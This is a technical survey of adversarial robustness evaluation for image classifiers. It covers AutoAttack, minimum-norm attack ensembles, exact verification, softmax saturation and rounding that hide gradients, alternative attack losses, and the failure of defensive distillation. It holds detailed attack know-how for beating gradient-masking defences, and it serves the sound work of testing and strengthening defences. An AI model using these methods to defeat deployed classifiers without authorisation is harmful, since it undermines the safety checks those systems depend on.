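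*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà et al., July 2025) groups the problems that undermine trust in robustness tests into three kinds: models and metrics that differ from paper to paper, library code that nobody has checked against the original, and unequal computing budgets. The paper connects these problems to the European AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust. A model could pass a test because the tester's copy of an attack was faulty, and the model's users would have no way of knowing. Anyone who reports a robustness figure should therefore also report the library, its version, the loss, and the number of restarts and passes.

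### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most published comparisons of defences use a fixed budget and a fixed set of attacks. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks in sequence:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy
2. APGD with a ratio of logit differences
3. FAB
4. Square, a black-box attack that uses no gradients

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The test has no settings to tune, so a team can't weaken it by choosing poor ones, and results from different teams are comparable.

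RobustBench publishes leaderboards ranking models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for L2 and L-infinity perturbations. The reference perturbation sizes on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. In Scionis and colleagues' ImageNet tests, they are 3 for L2 and 4/255 for L-infinity.

The number of passes AutoAttack makes depends on the model, because the later attacks skip pictures whose label has already changed. In the L2 tests of Scionis and colleagues, it made 195 passes per picture on a model where it changed every label, and 7,566 on one where 77% of the pictures kept theirs. An evaluator can't set this number in advance and has no standard way to use extra computing time for a stronger test. AutoAttack also doesn't estimate how many of the surviving pictures have an adversarial example that its four attacks missed.

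### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

In a July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues propose replacing the fixed perturbation budget with a curve over perturbation sizes, and letting the evaluator choose among three amounts of computation. They divide 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per picture among minimum-norm solvers, using the greedy procedure described earlier. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can continue a shorter run instead of starting again.

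They chose the allocation on 17 models and tested it on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, using 1,000 pictures for each model and norm. The table compares the 12,000-pass ensemble with AutoAttack on these 13 held-out defences. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norm | Index equal to or above AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy equal to or below AutoAttack's | Mean difference in robust accuracy |
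|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Under the L2 norm, the ensemble outperforms AutoAttack, sometimes by a large margin. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reported a robust accuracy of 20.3% and the ensemble 15.5%. AutoAttack used only about 2,200 passes on that model, which explains part of the difference. But on seven of the eight CIFAR-10 models, the smallest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack with fewer passes, using 4,000 while AutoAttack used between 5,800 and 7,100.

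AutoAttack was slightly better at the reference size for L-infinity, the norm that most defences target. The mean difference was only 0.2 percentage points, or two images in a thousand, so there is little reason to switch if you only need robust accuracy at 8/255.

The comparison by index deserves less weight than the comparison by robust accuracy. The frontier and the ensemble come from the same pool of solvers, which excludes AutoAttack. AutoAttack also returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve is convex, those lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. For L-infinity and L1, most of the differences in the index are below one percentage point, small enough for this error to matter.

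The ensembles cover L0, for which standard AutoAttack provides no baseline, and reached at least 98.1% of the frontier on all the held-out models. However, the pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack, by contrast, includes Square, which doesn't use gradients.

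### How rankings shift with the chosen size

The stronger argument for curves is that the models change rank as the perturbation size varies. Besides the CIFAR-10 shifts mentioned at the start, Scionis and colleagues found that all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

The more robust of two models at one perturbation size may not be the more robust over the whole range. At an L2 size of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity perturbations still classified 70.3% of images correctly under the largest ensemble of attacks, compared with 58.9% for a model trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together. The second model does better at larger sizes, and slightly better over the whole range.

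Scionis and colleagues rank defences over the whole range by dividing the area under each model's curve by the area under a defence frontier. The frontier uses the largest distance that any model in the comparison required for each picture. They call this ratio the Defense Optimality Index. The two CIFAR-10 models score 59.5% and 60.4%.

This index removes the need to choose ε, but its result still depends on the norm. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, the one that ranked first for L-infinity ranked 14th for L1 and 16th for L2. The index also weights all perturbation sizes equally, although small perturbations may matter much more in a given application. Two models with very different curves can have equal areas, so anyone choosing between them should look at the curves as well.

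Scionis and colleagues suggest that evaluators can save computation by rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, since more passes can only lower the new curve. This settles the two models' order within the benchmark but doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because its curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further.

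### How far the best attack is from the true minimum

Comparing attacks with one another doesn't show how much they all miss, but on small networks a verifier can. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn the network and the limit on perturbation size into linear constraints that a standard solver can search exhaustively.

The only difficult part is the ReLU. Suppose its input s can lie anywhere between −1 and 2 for the perturbations allowed. The verifier adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and describes the output v by four constraints:

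v ≥ 0, v ≥ s, v ≤ 2a, v ≤ s + (1 − a)

The constraints force v to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal s when a = 1, which are the two branches of max(0, s). The solver tries combinations of these switches, ruling out large groups at a time, until it finds an adversarial image or proves that none exists. A ReLU needs no switch if its input keeps the same sign for every allowed change to the image, so the number of remaining switches affects the solving time more than the size of the network does. For L-infinity changes of 0.1 on MNIST, two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each were compared. One had an average of 121 ReLUs that might switch and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had an average of 546 and took 136 seconds.

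A faster method lets a take any value between 0 and 1. This removes the switches from the problem but allows outputs that the real network can't produce. At s = 0, v can be as high as 2/3, although the true output is 0. If this looser problem has no adversarial picture, the network has none either, so the method gives a certified lower bound on the distance. The errors grow from layer to layer and make the bound too low.

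Tjeng and colleagues compared exact results with PGD, the standard fixed-budget attack, on an MNIST network trained to be certifiable against L-infinity perturbations of size 0.4. The error rate under PGD was 39.22%, but the verifier proved that the true rate under attack was 48.98%. The network mislabelled 26.13% of the pictures without any attack, so PGD missed 43% of the correctly labelled pictures that an attacker could change. With the same architecture trained and tested at size 0.1, PGD missed 11%. PGD was most likely to miss a picture whose smallest adversarial perturbation was just within the budget.

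This gap comes from one 2017 attack on networks trained in an unusual way, and a current ensemble of attacks might close much of it. It still shows that a reasonable attack can fall far short without any visible sign that it failed.

The certified bounds were looser than those from the attacks. On small networks not trained for certification, the best L-infinity lower bound was less than half the true minimum. A network that resists changes of 0.1 would get a certificate for only about 0.05. An evaluator with both an attack result and a certificate often knows little more than that the minimum lies between them.

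Carlini and colleagues used exact minima to check a defence as well as an attack, by comparing their small MNIST network with an adversarially trained copy. For the 35 cases that the solver finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean L-infinity minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated both distances by similar proportions, so its comparison of the networks was nearly right. The comparison could be misleading if an attack failed on only one of the networks.

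In their experiments, when the attack had settled on a perturbation larger than the minimum, moving its starting point slightly towards the true minimum led it there, but taking random steps before the descent did not help much. Agreement among random restarts is therefore weak evidence that an attack has found the minimum.

Missing cases also affect exact results. On the ordinary network, the attack's mean L-infinity distance was 0.042 in the cases that the solver finished, but 0.063 over all 90 cases. The cases it finished were mostly ones with small perturbations, so the measured gap between the attack's distance and the exact minimum may not hold for the others.

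Verification has improved since then, but large perturbations remain hard. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) narrows the gap for L2 perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, but notes that any relaxed bound of this kind becomes loose when the perturbation is large enough. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents an L0 verifier that certified 99.8% of candidate cases when three pixels could change and 86.6% when five could. *E-Globe* (2026) measures how far the upper bounds found by attacks are from the optimum. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, PGD's bounds were often off by more than 0.2, while those from the paper's own optimiser stayed within 0.005. These errors are in the quantity the verifier minimises at a fixed perturbation size, so they aren't comparable with the MNIST gaps above, which are in distance.

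### What a distance says about visibility

Even an exact minimum is only as meaningful as the norm used to measure it. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, where possible, leaves a faint grey background and a digit that anyone can read. Yet the L2 size of that change can approach 2.8, more than the average of 2.60 that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to reach the hardest target. L0 can mislead in the other direction, since a single white pixel on a black background has an L0 size of only 1 but is easy to see.

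An L-infinity perturbation of size 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. The classifier has to give that grey picture a single label, which is wrong for about nine tenths of a balanced ten-class test set, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy much above 10% at this size. A robust accuracy curve that extends this far, like the area under it, includes the effect of perturbations that erase the picture's content.

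Carlini and colleagues call better distance measures an important direction for research, and Tjeng and colleagues leave open how to define which altered pictures people would see as similar to the original. Their verifier could handle some alternatives, such as blurring, if linear constraints can describe the resulting pictures. Until a better measure is in common use, evaluators can show a few perturbed pictures beside the curve, at the perturbation sizes where they compare models.

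## What a saturated softmax does to the gradient, and which losses avoid it

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive constant doesn't change which logit is largest, so every label stays the same, and so does the smallest adversarial perturbation. But it does change the softmax output. When the logits are large, that output is almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the others, and small changes to the picture barely affect it. An attack that takes its gradient through the softmax may then have no usable gradient. Whether this happens depends on the loss, and sometimes on how the code computes it.

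### Three derivatives

Raising the logit Zᵢ increases both the numerator and the denominator of Fᵢ, while raising any other logit increases only the denominator. The quotient rule gives

∂Fᵢ/∂Zᵢ = Fᵢ(1 − Fᵢ)
∂Fᵢ/∂Zⱼ = −FᵢFⱼ for j ≠ i

The matrix of all these derivatives is the Jacobian of the softmax. The softmax is saturated when one probability is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, and every entry of the Jacobian then contains a factor close to 0.

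The chain rule extends these derivatives from the logits to the pixels. With y for the current class and t for a target class, three common quantities have these gradients:

- target probability: ∇Fₜ = Fₜ · Σ Fₖ ∇(Zₜ − Zₖ), summed over k ≠ t
- untargeted cross-entropy: ∇(−log F_y) = Σ Fₖ ∇(Zₖ − Z_y), summed over k ≠ y
- targeted cross-entropy: ∇(−log Fₜ) = Σ Fₖ ∇(Zₖ − Zₜ), summed over k ≠ t

When the model is confident in y, the gradient of the target probability vanishes because it contains the factor Fₜ, which is close to 0. The untargeted cross-entropy gradient also vanishes, because its weights add up to 1 − F_y. The targeted cross-entropy gradient does not vanish, because the derivative of the logarithm, 1/Fₜ, cancels the factor Fₜ. Its weights add up to 1 − Fₜ, which is close to 1, and nearly all of that weight falls on the current class, so the gradient is almost exactly ∇(Z_y − Zₜ),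 the same as for the margin loss.

These formulas show that Carlini and Wagner's explanation, that the gradient is tiny at the original image, holds for f4 (which uses Fₜ directly), the probability differences f2 and f3, and untargeted cross-entropy, which they did not test. It does not hold for the targeted cross-entropy f1, although they write that f1's gradient is identical to that of Fₜ.

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested two losses for attacking a network that writes captions for photographs, and their results support the same conclusion outside classification. The first loss was the negative log-probability of a chosen caption, which sums a targeted cross-entropy over its words. The second was a margin loss on the logits, which produced the chosen caption in 95.8% of cases. The paper reports similar results for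 the log-probability loss.

### The two-pixel example at five scales

Multiplying the margin of the two-pixel classifier by s gives s(6.1 − 3x₁ − 4x₂). This doesn't move the boundary, so the smallest perturbation inside the box is still (0.2, 0.1). At the original picture, the margin is s and its gradient has length 5s, so the gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy has length 5s/(1 + exp(s)).

| s | Gradient length, target probability | Gradient length, untargeted cross-entropy | Gradient length, targeted cross-entropy | Smallest perturbation |
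|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 25 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 0.224 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 500 | 0.224 |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻²¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²¹⁴ | 2,500 | 0.224 |

These are the values before any rounding. A plain gradient step on the untargeted cross-entropy would barely change the image at s = 20, even though the classifier is no more robust than at s = 1.

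Ordinary training can produce large logits, because scaling them up lowers the cross-entropy on every picture the network already gets right. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*, used this as a defence. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on clean pictures for up to 30,000 epochs, then achieved the same effect much faster by adding a loss term that directly rewards a larger margin. One network classified 89.05% of pictures correctly, both on clean pictures and under each of two attacks that use signed gradient steps. A second network scored 83.87% in all three tests. The most likely explanation for the identical scores is that the attacks' gradients were zero.

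Yang and colleagues claim that such a network resists every present and future white-box attack based on cross-entropy, but in their proof they differentiate only the untargeted loss. For a targeted attack, the derivative with respect to the target's logit is Fₜ − 1, which is close to −1 on these networks.

### What rounding adds

Most networks compute in 32-bit floating point, which stores about seven significant decimal digits. Softmax code normally subtracts the largest logit from every logit to avoid overflow. The top class then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, and a class whose logit is m lower contributes exp(−m). Rounding affects this calculation at two points.

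At a margin m of about 17, exp(−m) falls below half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can store, so the denominator rounds to 1 and the top probability becomes exactly 1. At a margin of about 103, exp(−m) itself becomes zero. This happens at about 87 if the hardware or its settings replace the very smallest numbers, called subnormals, with zero.

| Number format | Margin at which the top probability becomes 1 | Margin at which the smallest becomes 0 |
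|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 9.7 to 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87 to 103 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 708 to 744 |

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the upper limits in the last column. With several competing classes, the sum of their exponentials determines the first threshold, so the margin has to be slightly larger.

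Once the top probability is 1, it no longer indicates how far ahead the class is. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, made three adversarial pictures that an ImageNet network labelled "radio" with a probability of 1, although their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any genuine validation picture was about 52. An ordinary network can therefore pass the first 32-bit threshold on some pictures if the competing logits are low enough.

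When the margin is between 17 and 87, the computed gradient of untargeted cross-entropy can have the wrong direction as well as the wrong length. The derivative with respect to a wrong class's logit is Fₖ, which is tiny but not zero, while the derivative with respect to the current class's logit, F_y − 1, is computed as exactly zero. The gradient therefore still pushes the wrong classes' logits up but no longer pushes the current class's logit down.

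Suppose in the two-pixel example that the current class has logit s(6.1 − 3x₁) and the other class has logit 4sx₂. At s = 50, the 32-bit gradient is zero for pixel 1 and about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ for pixel 2, so an attack with signed steps brightens only pixel 2 until it is white. The margin is then 30, which is still above the first threshold, so the gradient for pixel 1 is still zero and the attack is stuck. A test for gradients that are zero everywhere would miss this problem. In 64-bit arithmetic, a margin of 30 is below the first threshold, so the gradient for pixel 1 becomes nonzero and the attack succeeds.

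Targeted cross-entropy also has a rounding problem, which better code removes. If the code computes the softmax and then takes its logarithm, the loss becomes infinite once Fₜ rounds to zero, and its gradient is infinity times zero, which evaluates to "not a number". Programmers often prevent this by replacing any probability below a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁷, with that threshold. Below the threshold, the loss is then constant and its gradient is exactly zero. In the two-pixel example, this already happens at a margin of about 16. With this replacement, Carlini and Wagner's account is also right for targeted cross-entropy, and it explains the failures they saw on distilled networks.

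The remedy is to compute the logarithm and the softmax in one operation, which many libraries call log-softmax. With M for the largest logit,

log Fₜ = Zₜ − M − log Σ exp(Zⱼ − M)

At s = 500, this operation gives a loss of 500 and a gradient of length 2,500, as in the table. It does not help with untargeted cross-entropy, whose exact gradient is tiny, or with a model that already ends in a softmax. Many libraries' cross-entropy functions expect logits and apply a softmax themselves, so the output of such a model goes through softmax twice. The loss then looks normal, but its gradient still vanishes in the first softmax.

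### Why no single constant works along the whole path

In a penalty attack, a large c cannot make up for a weak gradient if the gradient grows enormously on the way to the boundary, as Carlini and Wagner measured for f4. The softmax causes this growth. On 1,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at the start and steep at the boundary.

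In the two-pixel example with s = 20 and c = 1, the objective using f4 is 0.5 at the original picture and much lower, 0.05, at the true solution (0.2, 0.1). Gradient descent still never reaches that solution, because the loss is so flat near the original picture that the distance term stops the search after a change of about 10⁻⁷.

The search escapes only if c exceeds about 36,000. At the boundary, a c of 0.027 would be enough to hold the picture in place, so a value that lets the search escape is more than a million times too large there. With a step size of 0.01, each return to the boundary pushes both pixels to white, as happened to a lesser degree with the margin loss at c = 10. The margin loss has a gradient of length 100 along this whole path, so any c above 0.0067 gives the right solution, and a c only slightly above 0.0067 also lets the search settle.

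### Steps that ignore the gradient's length

At s = 20, plain gradient descent stalls, but attacks that use only the gradient's signs (such as iterative gradient sign) or rescale the gradient (such as DDN) can work on the same loss.

Attacks that take the gradient's sign or rescale it to a fixed length cannot use a gradient of exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image does not change. Rescaling would divide zero by zero, so code usually adds a small constant to the gradient's length before dividing. With a constant of 10⁻¹², a gradient of length 10⁻²⁰ produces a step only a hundred-millionth of the intended length. A random starting point helps only if it lands where the margin is small enough that the gradient does not round to zero.

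Rescaling can also fail while the gradient is still nonzero. Code normally computes the L2 length by squaring the entries and adding them up, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of any number smaller in magnitude than about 3 × 10⁻²³ rounds to zero. In the two-pixel example, the computed length is therefore zero from about s = 58, well before the gradient underflows. Dividing by the largest entry first, as sigma-zero does, avoids this. But no rescaling can restore the part of the direction that was lost when F_y − 1 rounded to zero.

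### Changing the scale or the precision

The simplest fix is to divide the logits by a constant before the softmax, which doesn't change any label. At s = 20, dividing by 20 brings the gradient of the two-pixel example back to 1.3. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same 100-step attack each time. The attack had hardly worked on the original logits, and the division sharply lowered the measured robustness.

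Dividing the logits by too large a constant causes a different problem. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, untargeted cross-entropy gives the nearest competitor 73% of the weight and the third class 27%. After division by 100, the two weights are almost equal, so nearly half the weight goes to a class that is further behind. An evaluator should therefore try several constants and keep the best result for each image.

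Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raises the first threshold from 17 to 37 and the second from about 100 to over 700. This is a useful diagnostic because it changes only the attack's rounding. If robust accuracy falls, the attack was missing adversarial examples because of rounding. If it doesn't, the margins may also exceed the new thresholds, or the exact gradient may be too small for an attack that depends on its length.

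The margin loss avoids the softmax, but its gradient grows in proportion to s. A constant c or a step size tuned on one network may therefore not suit another.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. With z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the three largest logits in descending order, their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(Z_y − max{Zₖ : k ≠ y}) / (z₁ − z₃)

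The attack maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which becomes positive when the predicted label changes. To compute the loss, take the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and reverse the sign. If the logits are 5, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/400, which is still −0.75. The same scaling raises the margin from 3 to 300 and lowers the cross-entropy from 0.066 to about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

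The loss needs at least three classes, so it cannot be used on the two-pixel example. The targeted version has Z_y − Zₜ in the numerator and needs at least four classes, because it replaces z₃ in the denominator with the average of z₃ and z₄. Without the average, a target in third place would make the numerator and the denominator equal, and the loss would be −1 regardless of the perturbation.

The ratio's scale invariance has a drawback, because the attack can improve the loss by lowering the third logit, which has no effect on the margin. At logits 5, 2 and 1, the gradient is −1/16 for the correct class, 4/16 for the second and −3/16 for the third, so the attack pushes the third class down three times as hard as the correct class. Lowering the third logit from 1 to −1 improves the loss from −0.75 to −0.5 but leaves the margin at 3. Cross-entropy had a similar flaw in the earlier three-class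 example. The plain margin is the safer choice for a minimum-norm search.

In a fixed-budget test on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, the logit losses reduced robust accuracy more than cross-entropy did on average. With APGD, robust accuracy averaged 54.0% for cross-entropy, 49.5% for the margin loss and 48.5% for the ratio loss. In a comparison of the best run for each model, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than the ratio loss and never more than 5% better. For L2, the choice of loss made little difference.

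The ratio probably did better in the L-infinity test because its denominator changed the direction of the steps, not because the ratio is scale-invariant. These attacks use signed steps, which don't depend on the scale of the loss unless the numbers underflow or overflow.

### Losses designed against rounding errors

In 2023, Yu and Xu proposed a loss called MIFPE, short for minimising the impact of floating-point errors. It divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, then applies cross-entropy. The attack treats that gap as a constant when it differentiates, so the gradient, unlike that of the ratio, has no term from the denominator. In the two-pixel example, the rescaled margin is always 1 before the label changes, so the gradient at the original picture has length 1.3 for every s.

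As the image approaches the boundary, the gap shrinks and the gradient grows without limit. At an unscaled margin of 0.01, the gradient's length is 134. This growth is harmless with signed or normalised steps, but in a penalty attack it would bring back the problem of finding one c that works along the whole path.

The 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues refines this loss by rescaling the gap to a value t* instead of 1. The method recomputes t* before every step to make the computed gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. With two classes, t* is about 1.28 before the label changes, and the gradient is only 4% larger than with a gap of 1. Saturation can shrink a gradient by a factor of millions, so a gain of this size is unlikely to matter much.

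Their experiments support this. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent with each loss in 30 tests of defended models. The table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models at an L-infinity perturbation size of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The team that built the first defence also built the one whose logits Croce and Hein divided.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Gap of 1 | Gap of t* | AutoAttack |
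|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Uncovering limits, larger network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

On the first model, cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by 39 percentage points, and any of the four logit-based losses would have revealed the error. Such cases are rare. Cross-entropy beat the margin loss in 12 of the 30 tests, though never by more than a percentage point. When compute allows two runs, it is therefore better to use both losses and keep the worse result for the model on each image.

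Yu and colleagues report that both rescaled losses always beat cross-entropy, and conclude that rounding errors are one of its core weaknesses. Their published results include one exception, an MNIST model on which cross-entropy was stronger by 0.01 to 0.02 points. More seriously, rescaling also changes how the loss weights the competing classes, which could explain gains of one to three points on models that aren't saturated. The comparison doesn't include plain cross-entropy in 64-bit arithmetic, which would separate the effect of rounding from the effect of reweighting. It also covers only untargeted attacks, although the paper's theory treats targeted ones too.

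On the MMA model, even the best rescaled loss left robust accuracy seven points above the figure from AutoAttack, which uses far more steps and tries nine target classes in turn. A loss free of rounding errors can still lead a single run to a poor local solution.

### When one logit dominates the margin

The gradient of the margin loss combines two terms, one for lowering the current class's logit and one for raising a competitor's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and Bailey, 2020) describes models on which one term's gradient is much larger than the other's and pulls the attack in a poor direction.

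In an example with a different pair of pixels, the margin starts at 1 and both pixels have room to brighten. The current class's logit falls by 4 per unit of change in pixel 1. The competitor's logit rises by 1 per unit of change in pixel 2 for the first 0.1, and by 10 per unit after that. The initial gradient points mostly along pixel 1, and following it leads to the boundary at a distance of 0.243. No small step from there reaches a closer point on the boundary, but the true minimum distance is 0.176, at about (0.066, 0.164), where most of the change is in pixel 2.

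All the gradients in this example are of ordinary size, so neither rescaling nor higher precision would help. A search that first raises only the competitor's logit gets past the slow stretch of pixel 2, and can then find the smaller perturbation by switching to the whole margin.

The margin decomposition attack of Ma and colleagues applies this principle by attacking the two terms separately, in two stages. Of 17 defences published since 2018, they found six with imbalanced gradients, and their attack lowered the robustness of these six by 2% more than the best single attack did. This is much less than the 39 points that saturation can hide, but it applies to models that pass every check for vanishing gradients.

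### Models that average probabilities

An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and combines their outputs. In *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018), the ensemble's output is the average of its members' probabilities. This ensemble has no logits of its own, so an evaluator can't simply switch to the margin loss.

Targeted cross-entropy is safe for a single network, but its gradient can vanish for an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities. Suppose there are two members and two classes, and the target's logit leads by 20 in the first member but trails by 30 in the second. The target's average probability is just under one half, so the ensemble keeps its label. Both members' gradients have nearly vanished, because the first assigns almost all its probability to the target and the second assigns almost all of its to the current class. The remaining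 gradient is scaled by about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and it weights the first member about 22,000 times as heavily as the second, although the second is the one that has to change.

Averaging the members' logits restores the gradient but changes the classifier. Suppose the target's logit leads by 40 in one member of a three-member ensemble and trails by 10 in the other two. Its average lead is 6.7, which would meet the attack's success criterion. But its average probability is about 1/3, so the real ensemble still gives the original label. Grefenstette and colleagues average probabilities in the ensembles they test, and logits in a separate pair of networks that supplies their black-box attacks.

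A safer loss sums the margin losses of the ensemble's members, each clipped at zero, so a large margin in one member cannot offset a positive loss in another. When the sum reaches zero, every member ranks the target class first or tied for first. The ensemble's label can change without every member doing so, which means the perturbation may be larger than the minimum. The attack should therefore check the real ensemble's label at every step and save the smallest perturbation that changes it.

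The choice of loss also matters for Bayesian neural networks, which treat their weights as random and average the outputs over many draws. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that for some losses the order of averaging and differentiating changes the result. With the margin against a fixed class, the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss equals the average of the gradients from single draws, whereas with cross-entropy the two generally differ. Code that averages the gradients of separate cross-entropies therefore optimizes a different objective from the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction.

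The equality holds for whatever outputs the model averages. If the model averages probabilities, the margin between them is again Carlini and Wagner's f2, and its gradient vanishes when every draw is confident. An evaluator who uses the margin between logits instead has to check the final label on the averaged probabilities, with enough draws to make that label stable.

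## Defensive distillation: failed attacks taken for robustness

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to make a classifier more robust without changing its architecture or training it on adversarial images. Existing attacks, which had nearly always worked, almost always failed on the resulting networks. Other researchers soon found that the attacks failed because the softmax was saturated, and that adversarial images still existed close to the originals.

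The method adapts distillation, a technique for training a small network to imitate a large one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size:

1. Choose a temperature T, such as 100. Train the first network with its logits divided by T before the softmax.
2. Run this network on the training pictures, still at temperature T, and replace each picture's label with the probabilities it gives. These are called soft labels.
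3. Train the second network on the soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new pictures.

The soft label of a badly written 7 might be 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to make the second network less overconfident and more reliable on pictures outside its training set. But they point out that a perfectly trained second network would give the same outputs as the first. Any gain over the first network would therefore have to come from imperfect training.

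### The argument for a high temperature

With logits divided by T, the derivative of a class probability with respect to pixel j is

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₖ Fₖ · ∂(Zᵢ − Zₖ)/∂xⱼ

Papernot and colleagues conclude from this formula that raising T shrinks all these derivatives if the logits stay fixed. This is true when the logits are small. In the two-pixel example, raising T from 1 to 100 cuts the gradient of the target's probability from 0.98 to 0.0125. But if the logits are 20 times larger, raising T from 1 to 20 increases that gradient from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.98, because the softmax is no longer saturated.

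A network trained at T = 100 can lower its cross-entropy by making its logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T. The two-pixel classifier would need a margin of 100 at the original picture to give the same probabilities as before, and its gradient would again be 0.98.

Step 4 removes the division but leaves the large logits. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the target's probability falls to 2 × 10⁻⁴¹, while the smallest perturbation is still 0.224. Papernot and colleagues said they had only an intuition about this step. They expected the low sensitivity from training to carry over because the weights don't change, and they left a formal analysis for later.

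The gradients were indeed tiny, because the network's probabilities are flat around most pictures. But the network had not become smoother, since its probabilities change abruptly at the boundary. In the two-pixel example, they change 100 times as fast there as they did before.

### The evidence for the defence

The main test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which tries to reach a target label by changing as few pixels as possible. It works in rounds:

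1. For each pair of pixels, add up the derivatives of the target's output with respect to the two pixels, and call the sum α. Do the same for the outputs of all the other classes together, and call that sum β.
2. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, choose the one with the largest value of −αβ. Brightening these two pixels should raise the target's output and lower the others.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and repeat. Stop when the picture gets the target label or more than 112 pixel values have changed.

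Papernot and colleagues attacked 100 pictures from each dataset, once for each of the nine wrong labels, making 900 attempts per network. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, while the gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰. At T = 100, the average gradient magnitude was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 pictures without distillation. The team also reported that the average smallest change needed on MNIST rose from 1.55% of the pixels (about 12) to 14.08% (about 110).

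Papernot et al. took the small gradients as a sign of a smoother model, and the larger number of pixels the attack had to change as a sign of robustness. They conceded that other attacks might work, but wrote that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it.

Some of their own figures suggested a different explanation. Most of the distilled CIFAR-10 network's gradients were zero or close to the smallest numbers their 32-bit arithmetic could represent. This format loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and cannot represent nonzero values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵.

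The pixel counts had a similar problem. The limit of 112 pixels is 14.3% of an MNIST digit, so an average of 14.08% is close to the maximum possible. It reflects the limit set on the attack rather than the distance to the decision boundary.

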